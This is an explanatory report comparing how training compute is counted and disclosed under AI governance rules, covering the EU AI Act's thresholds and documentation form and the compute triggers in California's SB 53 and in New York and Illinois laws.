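Experiments are probably the largest item. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, published their research and development spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* used those documents to estimate how much of that spending went into final runs. The evidence covers only three companies and measures spending in dollars rather than FLOP. In the invented model, everything except the teacher and the experiments comes to 1.1×10^26 FLOP, or 27% of the compute once the experiments are added, which fits Epoch AI's finding.

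### The rules, item by item

Several organisations have written rules or definitions for what counts toward total training compute. The table compares five of them. "No mention" means the wording leaves the question open. The Index column is based on the Index's one-sentence definitions of its indicators.

| Activity | 2025 Transparency Index | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, Annex A.1 | California SB 53 |
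|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | No mention | No mention | Counts | Counts | Counts, on a natural reading |
| Private synthetic data | No mention | No mention | Left out if other models could reuse it | Counts, including discarded samples | No mention |
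| Training the teacher | No mention | No mention | Left out | Left out | No mention |
| Training reward models | No mention | No mention | Mostly left out | Left out | No mention |
| Failed experiments | Only in the R&D figure | Left out | Left out | Left out | No mention |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asks for both the compute of the "final training run" and the compute used to build the model "including experiments". This separates the two items that differ most in size. Another indicator covers the models from which the developer derived its own, including any teacher, but a company can satisfy it by naming those models without giving a compute figure.

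The Frontier Model Forum published its guidance in May 2024, before reasoning models became common, which may explain why the guidance covers neither synthetic data nor the answers generated for reinforcement learning. It excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That reasoning doesn't settle whether to count a teacher model, whose outputs are in the student model's training data. If a developer merges models and trains the result further as one model, the Forum counts all the parts. It also suggests that a developer with many variants of one model report only the best one about every six months, which would limit the work that continuous updates create.

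In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. Under this test, generating answers during reinforcement learning counts because they come from the model as it is at that point in training, but generating a general collection of synthetic text does not, since another developer could train on it too.

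They apply the test to Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. To teach Tülu which answers people prefer, AllenAI had several models answer a set of prompts, had another capable model grade the answers, and trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse ones. The test excludes most of this computation because others could reuse the graded answers, but it counts the training itself. The starting model's scores for each pair are also specific to Tülu, so others could not reuse them in the same way.

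The European Commission's position changed during 2025. In April, the European Commission proposed to count synthetic data but leave out everything before the large pre-training run, such as prototypes and small test runs. It did not mention teachers. The final guidelines, from July, start from a broader principle in Annex A.1: developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex then lists exceptions, which the European Commission may change as technology develops:

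- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data
- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- experiments that helped only by teaching the developer's staff something
- the training of teachers
- the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and of other auxiliary models
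- recomputation to save memory

For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the annex defines "training compute" more narrowly, as only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The invented model would have 7×10^25 FLOP by that definition and 1.1×10^26 by the cumulative one. Two figures can therefore both follow the EU guidelines but measure different things. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

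California's legislature defined which computation counts. Under the definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, the total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Computing "for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the answers. The list omits synthetic data, but "shall include" sets a minimum, so developers may still have to count it.

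California and the European Commission differ less on models built from other models. The Commission counts the computation used to train any existing parameters that a developer merges or starts from, and SB 53 adds the computation used for later changes to that of the original run. Under either rule, a full total for the Thomson model would include the training of Qwen3.5-397B, which Thomson's published total left out.

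### The invented model under each rule

Heim and Koessler offer the simplest rule in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend focusing on the large pre-training run, because scaling laws describe that compute best. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that are hard to game. They would go much further than Heim and Koessler in at least one respect, since their objection to DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 implies that the total should include the teacher model's compute.

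| Rule | Total of the items it counts | Total with every unmentioned item added | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | 6×10^25 | – | No |
| Index, final training run | 7×10^25 | 2.1×10^26 | Unclear |
| Index, including R&D | 3.7×10^26 | 5.1×10^26 | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | 7×10^25 | 2.1×10^26 | Unclear |
| Erben and colleagues | 9×10^25 | – | No |
| Commission, April draft | 1.1×10^26 | 2.1×10^26 | Yes |
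| Commission, Annex A.1 | 1.1×10^26 | – | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 9×10^25 | 5.1×10^26 | Unclear |
| Casper and colleagues | At least 1.7×10^26 | – | Yes |

The row for Erben and colleagues assumes that the synthetic data is ordinary text that other models could use. Their rule and the Commission's give different results only because of the private synthetic data. In California, if a court or regulator left out teacher models and experiments, the model would be above 10^26 if the synthetic data counted and below it otherwise. California's definition is therefore unclear on a common activity that can change the result.

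This model exceeds the EU's own threshold of 10^25 FLOP under every rule, but a model that used a tenth as much compute for everything could fall on either side of it. Annex A.1 would put the smaller model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer published its synthetic data, the total would fall to 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, although the model would be the same. The Commission's reason for the exception makes sense for a developer that finds such data on the internet, but much less sense for the one that generated the data and knows how much compute that took.

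Recomputation can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the computation from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, which would add 2×10^25 FLOP to the hypothetical model's pre-training. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation. SB 53 has no such exception, so a developer that counted every operation its chips performed would reach 1.1×10^26 FLOP in California, even without counting synthetic data.

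The permitted errors are large compared with these differences. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so the true value behind a report of 1.1×10^26 could be anywhere from 7.7×10^25 to 1.43×10^26. The Frontier Model Forum allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%, as the Commission's April draft did. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. Generating the synthetic data that decides the invented model's status accounts for 18% of its total under Annex A.1.

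The hardest question to settle on principle is whether a teacher model's computation should count toward its student's total. Never counting it would let a developer shift computation from the model it releases to one it keeps private. But if it always counted, ten students of one teacher would each include all of the teacher's computation, and a developer whose model learned from another company's would have to guess a figure that the other company keeps secret. Leaving teachers out matters less when one company trains both models, because SB 53 covers a developer that has trained a model above the threshold even if it never releases that model. The teacher in the invented example would not by itself bring its developer under the law, however, because it used exactly 10^26 FLOP and the definition requires more.

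A developer could avoid most of these arguments by publishing the compute for each activity separately. With the six figures for the invented model, a reader could calculate the total under any of the rules, including future ones. A single total of 1.1×10^26 is much less useful because a reader cannot tell how much to subtract to compare it with a pre-training figure.

### Whether compute still indicates capability

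A more basic objection is that total compute matters less than it used to, whichever activities are counted. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She also argued that thresholds depend on predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, which nobody can do well enough.

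Erben and colleagues concede much of this in their study for the Joint Research Centre, though the study does not represent the Centre's position. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Compute also gives some indication of average performance over many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. This is a serious weakness for a safety rule, because regulators worry about particular abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon.

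Training methods can also matter more than scale. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute originally used to train it. Small models trained this way still seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones, so the result only weakens the link between compute and capability.

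According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, until GPT-5. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would put the older model first. None of the counting rules includes the computation that reasoning models do while answering users, because it happens after training.

Even the organisations that wrote the rules defend compute only as a stopgap. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on what models can do.

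The main reply, as with BIS's proposed rule, is that nobody has a better measure that is available before training. In 2025, the European Commission considered benchmarks too immature to decide whether even a finished model was general-purpose. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will pass a threshold. Compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold directs attention to the developers with the most money and spares small ones an expensive assessment.

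This reply works best if compute only selects models for closer examination. Erben and colleagues suggest raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can separately designate a dangerous model that used less compute. A fixed threshold needs regular review, because more efficient training lets developers build more capable models below it. California's AGORA text requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models it covers.

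The reply is much weaker for the wider totals. The European Commission accepted in its draft that developers may not know before pre-training how much compute the later stages will add. The developer of the invented model could have reported 6×10^25 FLOP in advance, but the further 5×10^25 that takes the model past 10^26 under Annex A.1 might have become clear only months later, when it had a model it could test directly.

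## August 2025: what EU law requires developers to document, and who sees it

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to document the compute used to train it, wherever the company is based. The EU AI Act does not require the company to publish the figure, and in most cases the AI Office sees it only on request. If the training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, however, the developer must notify the European Commission and include an estimate of the amount used.

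### Documentation under Article 53

Article 53 requires developers to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include "the computational resources used to train the model ...", the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Since FLOP is only an example, a developer could argue that GPU-hours satisfy the annex.

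The article also requires developers to write a second set of documents for companies that build the model into their own products, and to publish a summary of the training data, but neither has to state how much compute was used in training.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's guidelines therefore add an indicative criterion that a model probably qualifies if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. A smaller model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on more data. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5×10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters,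 trained on 36 trillion tokens, used 1.3×10^23.

The criterion has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify.

GPT-3, released in 2020, used about three times the criterion's 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, a developer could reach 10^23 FLOP for about $140,000. The duty to document compute therefore covers many companies that would not have had to report under the 2023 US order.

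### The 10^25 presumption and the two-week notice

Article 51 classes a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

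The developer first has to submit a notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, part of its online guide to the Act, the notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of the moment "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the guidelines, the notice should give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer estimated it.

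A developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The European Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, along with test scores the model has achieved or is likely to achieve. It will not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

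This procedure matters more the longer the threshold stays at 10^25, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. A model slightly above the threshold might have counted as most advanced in 2023 but not in 2026. The Commission can exempt such models individually from the extra duties after their developers have notified it.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers that an existing law gives it. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It has apparently not done so, because the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update,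 and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

The case for raising the threshold rests on the growth of training compute. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest runs grew at that rate, a threshold that kept pace with them would have risen at least 32-fold in two and a half years. The threshold is also cheaper to reach than it once seemed. An older European Commission question-and-answer page gave the cost of a 10^25 run as tens of millions, while Erben and colleagues estimate about $7 million.

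Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with a review twice a year. Raising it would also reduce disclosure. Developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to send the Commission a compute figure without being asked, and some developers of open-source models in this range would no longer have to document compute at all.

### Modified, open-source and older models

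A company that modifies another company's model can take on a developer's duties. The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that takes on these duties has to document only its modification. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

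To apply the rule, the company needs the original model's total training compute, which most leading developers keep secret. If it cannot know or estimate that total, its limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Suppose the original used 5×10^25 FLOP. A company that knew this could use up to 1.7×10^25 before becoming responsible. If the original developer's secrecy left the company unable to estimate the total, the limit would fall to 3.3×10^24, a fifth as much.

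The missing figure could decide whether the developer of the Thomson model, which added 4.6×10^23 FLOP of training to Qwen3.5-397B, is responsible under the one-third rule. If Qwen's training total were known, the developer would be responsible only if that total was less than about 1.4×10^24 FLOP. If it were unknown, the limit would depend on whether Qwen is legally a model with systemic risk. The added training is well below the 3.3×10^24 FLOP limit for modifying such a model, but 14 times the limit for modifying any other.

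Under the final guidelines, a model remains the same model through everything its developer does to it after the large pre-training run, including further training and updates after release. The developer must keep tracking the model's total training compute and notify the Commission if later updates take it past the threshold.

Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, must not charge for it, and must publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. A model does not qualify if its licence excludes commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Developers do not have to publish training compute to qualify, so an open-source developer below the systemic-risk level may not have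 to disclose the figure to anyone.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is estimated at 9.7×10^24 FLOP. At that level, its developer would be exempt if the model met the other conditions, but with only 4% more compute, the developer would have to provide the full documentation as well as the notice.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4 and Grok 3. The Commission counts later training as part of the same model, so a developer could arguably release an improved version of an old model in 2026 and wait until 2027 to document it.

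### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, but the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code is meant to serve until there are official technical standards, which would give developers a stronger legal position.

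Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the transparency chapter, which contains the main commitments on documenting compute.

Meta and xAI have the same legal duty to document compute as the other developers, but they must show in another way that they meet it. The European Commission expects companies outside the code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why those measures are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, and it may reduce a fine if they have kept their commitments.

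Signatories promise to document all the information listed in the code's *Model Documentation Form*, though they may use a different layout. They also promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of the information but does not require them to publish any of it.

### What the form records

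The form specifies a different level of detail for each recipient. These are the fields from which a reader could learn or estimate compute:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | Nothing |
| Method of measuring compute | Description | The same | Nothing |
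| Training time | Days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Compute to run the model on a set task | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Total, to at least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
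| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |

Only the companies in the last column receive their information without having to request it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. A developer can therefore keep a completed form for years without any official reading it.

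A developer may enter "N/A" for energy if its cloud or chip supplier has not provided the necessary information. The compute field has no such option, which is reasonable because a developer can calculate FLOP from its own design or logs.

A national authority learns very little from the order of magnitude, because totals of 1.1×10^25 and 9×10^25 both appear as 10^25. The form also doesn't specify whether to round, so a developer could record 9.7×10^24 as either 10^24 or 10^25, and only the second reaches the law's 10^25 threshold.

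The AI Office gets much more, but no field in the form specifically requires two numbers the Office would need to check the compute total. The architecture formula needs the number of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model, and the hardware formula needs utilisation. A developer could include both in its descriptions of the design and method.

Rounding weakens the hardware check further. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.285 million chip-days, which rounds to 1×10^6 at one significant figure. Combined with Meta's published FLOP total, the rounded figure implies utilisation of about 44% instead of 35%. Both are plausible for a large run, so the AI Office would not notice the difference, though it would still catch a fivefold or tenfold error.

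The form also has a single field for training compute, with no breakdown by stage. The AI Office must rely on the description of the method to learn whether the total includes, for example, the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

### Two significant figures and a 30% margin

Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most 5%, far less than the 30% error that the guidelines allow in the estimate. If one developer reports 2.3×10^25 FLOP and another 2.9×10^25, the AI Office cannot be sure which model used more compute.

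The margin also affects who has to notify. An estimate of 9.0×10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but the model could have used 1.17×10^25. Under the guidelines, the developer compares its estimate, not the top of the range, with the threshold, and then has to monitor how much compute it actually uses.

An official can still use the second digit to repeat the developer's calculation and look for mistakes, or to compare the figure in the notice with the one in the later documentation, but shouldn't read it as a sign of accuracy.

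The European Commission justifies the 30% margin by saying that precise estimates are difficult, especially before training ends. That is a good reason for a wide margin in an early notice, but a much weaker one for a finished model, when the developer has logs of the whole run. The guidelines apply the same margin to both. A narrower margin for the final estimate would make the two significant figures more meaningful.

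Article 53(5) lets the Commission set a measurement method through a delegated act, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. The *Model Documentation Form* addresses this gap by requiring developers to describe their own method, and the non-binding guidelines let them choose which method to use.

Erben and colleagues had recommended that developers calculate both estimates and take the harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the lower number. For two estimates A and B, it is

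2 · A · B / (A + B)

Suppose a model's training compute is estimated at 8×10^24 FLOP from its architecture and 1.6×10^25 from the hardware. These estimates differ by a factor of two, the largest difference Erben and colleagues consider normal. Their harmonic mean is 1.07×10^25, just above the threshold. Under the Commission's rules, the developer could report only the lower figure if it honestly believed that figure was accurate to within 30%. The two estimates cannot both be that accurate, because their ranges do not overlap, but a developer that calculates only one would not discover the conflict.

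### When a developer "knows"

The two-week deadline depends on when a developer knows that its model will pass 10^25. Erben and colleagues divide development into six stages:

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough model size and the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Design, rough parameter count and amount of data |
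| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings tested on smaller models |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips assigned to the run |
| Start of training | First day | Actual speed and use of the chips |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total |

They recommend the fourth stage as the trigger because the developer then has a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. Their timings for this stage are inconsistent. In the table, it falls between days and two weeks before training, but in their summary, a developer would know one to three weeks before training and settle how much compute to use three to four weeks before.

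These differences determine whether the Commission is notified before training starts. A developer that knows four weeks ahead that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP must send its notice at least two weeks before the run starts. One that knows only two days ahead can wait until the twelfth day of training. A run on 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 30 hours at the speed estimated earlier.

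The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run, but sets no number of days. Developers should notify it if they can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The Commission's reasoning, which comes from the Act, is that companies assign compute to a training run in advance and so can work out the total.

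How early a company can know depends mostly on how far above the threshold it plans to go. If a developer settles on 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens during architectural design, the formula gives 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and the model would still be above 10^25 even if the plan later shrank to a third of that. This developer knows one to three months before training and has no good reason to delay the notice until the fourth stage. A developer planning for 1.1×10^25 might not know until it had run its scaling experiments or decided how much reinforcement learning to do.

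The Commission gave developers until 16 August 2025 to notify it of models that were already in training, or planned, when the law began to apply, although it could not issue fines for another year.

### Proposals for disclosure before training

The EU notice is one of several ways to tell governments or the public about a large run before it finishes. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a much longer list of disclosures, based on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Those companies promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. They could withhold sensitive details from the public but would share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

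| Rule or proposal | When | Compute information | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's proposed rule | Each quarter, covering plans for the next six months | That a run will pass 10^26 operations | US government |
| EU notice | Within two weeks of knowing | Estimated FLOP and method | European Commission |
| Erben and colleagues | 3–4 weeks before training, after training, and when the model is final | Estimate, chips, utilisation, number format and planned duration | Regulator |
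| Belfield | Before training | Expected FLOP, dates, and the cluster's location and computing power | Public or trusted governments |

BIS would have received the earliest notice, but the notice itself would have contained the least information. The EU notice gives an actual estimate. It gives the chip count and running time, which Erben and colleagues would include, only if the developer puts them in its description of the method. Without those inputs, the Commission would have to ask for more information before it could check the estimate.

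Belfield argues that early disclosure would help governments and outside testers prepare. If an AI safety institute knows when training will end, it can have staff ready to test the model. Belfield also wants companies to disclose expected capabilities, data, security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. Officials could compare the expected compute, duration, data and capabilities, which scaling laws imply should be roughly consistent with one another. After release, they could check whether the company had done what it said.

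Erben and colleagues are less optimistic about what a regulator could learn before there is a model to test, so they suggest three reports. The first lets the regulator prepare, and the other two provide evidence about the model.

Belfield considers two objections from companies. One is the extra work, which would be small for compute, as it would have been under BIS's rule. The other is that rivals could learn about costs, performance and release dates. This is a serious objection to publishing release dates, since a competitor could bring its own release forward. It is a weaker objection to publishing only the FLOP total, though even that would reveal the scale of a company's next model months before launch.

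Belfield leaves open which items companies should publish and which they should give only to governments. For compute, a reasonable compromise is that companies could give governments the expected total before training and publish the final total at release. Governments would get advance warning and rivals would learn nothing before the launch, but schools, employers and others outside government would lose the preparation time Belfield wants them to have.

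## 2025 and 2026: US state laws that use compute as a trigger

The EU requires developers above its threshold to send the European Commission an estimate of their training compute. California's SB 53 also has a compute threshold, but only to define which developers and models it covers. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same threshold. None of the three state laws requires a developer to state its compute in a public report.

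### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same threshold the revoked federal order used. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company is a "frontier developer" once it has started to train a model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

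Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on the compute it uses itself. Suppose a company spends 3×10^25 operations on further training of an open-weight model whose original developer used 2×10^26. The result is a frontier model because the original run counts toward the 10^26 threshold. On the most natural reading, though, the company is not a frontier developer, because its own compute is below that threshold. It therefore doesn't need to know the original developer's total, which it would need under the EU's one-third rule.

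### What a transparency report contains

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
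- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

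The report doesn't have to state the training compute. It also doesn't have to include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the chips or the training time, so a reader can't use either formula to estimate the total.

The developer's safety framework also does not have to cover compute. Its ten required subjects include cybersecurity and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Normally every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office. Neither filing has to state how much compute a model used.

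SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's rules on measurement. It sets no method or margin of error, and it does not require a company to keep a record of how it calculated its total. A company that concludes its model used 9.8×10^25 operations does not have to tell anyone.

### What a reader can infer

If a company says it is publishing a report because SB 53 covers the model, it discloses that the model used more than 10^26 operations. This can be useful when outside estimates are poor. For a model with an interval as wide as Epoch AI's for GPT-5, such a statement would raise the lower end from about 2×10^24 to 10^26 operations, narrowing the range from a thousandfold to twentyfold.

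However, the statement has to be explicit. SB 53 lets a developer put the required items in an ordinary model card, and many cards for much smaller models already give a release date, languages and intended uses. A card that includes every required item is therefore not evidence that the model is above the threshold. Safety frameworks are not evidence either, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily before the law.

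The lack of a report is even harder to interpret. The model may be below 10^26 operations, or the developer may have used it only internally, since developers don't have to publish until they make a model available to others. The developer may also have left synthetic data, which SB 53 does not mention, out of its compute count. A published report doesn't give an upper limit on compute either, because it would have to include the same items for a model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations as for one trained with 5×10^27.

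### False statements, penalties and employees

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A false compute total does not clearly fall under the ban, but it could if, for example, a company promised in its framework to repeat its safety tests whenever training compute quadrupled, then understated its compute to explain why it had skipped them. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would protect an honest, reasonable estimate that proved wrong.

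A company that falsely put a model's training compute below 10^26 operations and published no report would violate the duty to publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier, so the fine for one missing report would be less than 1% of the training cost.

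The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would have to publish the basic report but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

Employees could reveal a miscount. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, and must tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Hiding a frontier model by undercounting its compute would qualify, but publishing a wrong total for a model otherwise reported correctly probably would not. The engineers who run the chips know the compute best, but many of them may not manage risk as part of their job. Those engineers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower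 law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that. The compute threshold helps companies tell in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because usually only the developer knows how much compute it used. Publishing the figure would help, but the review covers only definitions, so the Legislature would have to add compute to the required contents of reports.

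### How the compute tests changed

California first tried to regulate these models with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the bill would have covered two kinds of models trained before 2027. The first was any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average market prices for cloud computing. The second was any model made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3×10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body called the Frontier Model Division would have set the compute thresholds.

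The cost test would have made coverage depend on chip rental prices. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost more than $100 million only if the chips rent for more than about $1.42 an hour. Two developers who trained identical models a year apart could have had different duties because rental prices had changed. Developers would have had to estimate a market price as well as a compute total.

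*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that supply computing power. SB 53 places duties only on developers, so it gives the state no evidence from suppliers to check a developer's compute total.

An earlier draft of SB 53 applied to any "large developer", defined only by the 10^26 threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The $500 million revenue test was added later and exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties. A company without an SB 53 framework could therefore still have trained a model above the threshold.

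One version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, according to the author's statement in a California Legislature bill analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the threshold.

### New York's registration

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The original version had both the 10^26 threshold and a test of more than $100 million in compute costs, while the final version uses California's definitions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

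The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires the same items in a transparency report as SB 53, so it does not require a compute figure either. Unlike SB 53, it also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes.

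The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will give the public a state record of which companies acknowledge that they have trained, or have begun to train, a model above 10^26, which California's law does not provide. Because a developer must file before it develops such a model in New York, a new name on the list could reveal a company's first run of that size before the model is released. The list will not show which model passed the threshold or by how much.

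New York could also ask developers for compute figures without passing another law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. From 2028, the New York office must publish an annual report, which can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could include the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as BIS could have done after its 2024 survey.

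### Illinois's auditors

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue tests as the other two laws and requires the same contents in a transparency report. It also requires a disclosure statement like New York's. Developers must renew the statement every year, and Illinois's emergency management agency can expand it.

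Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can limit note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

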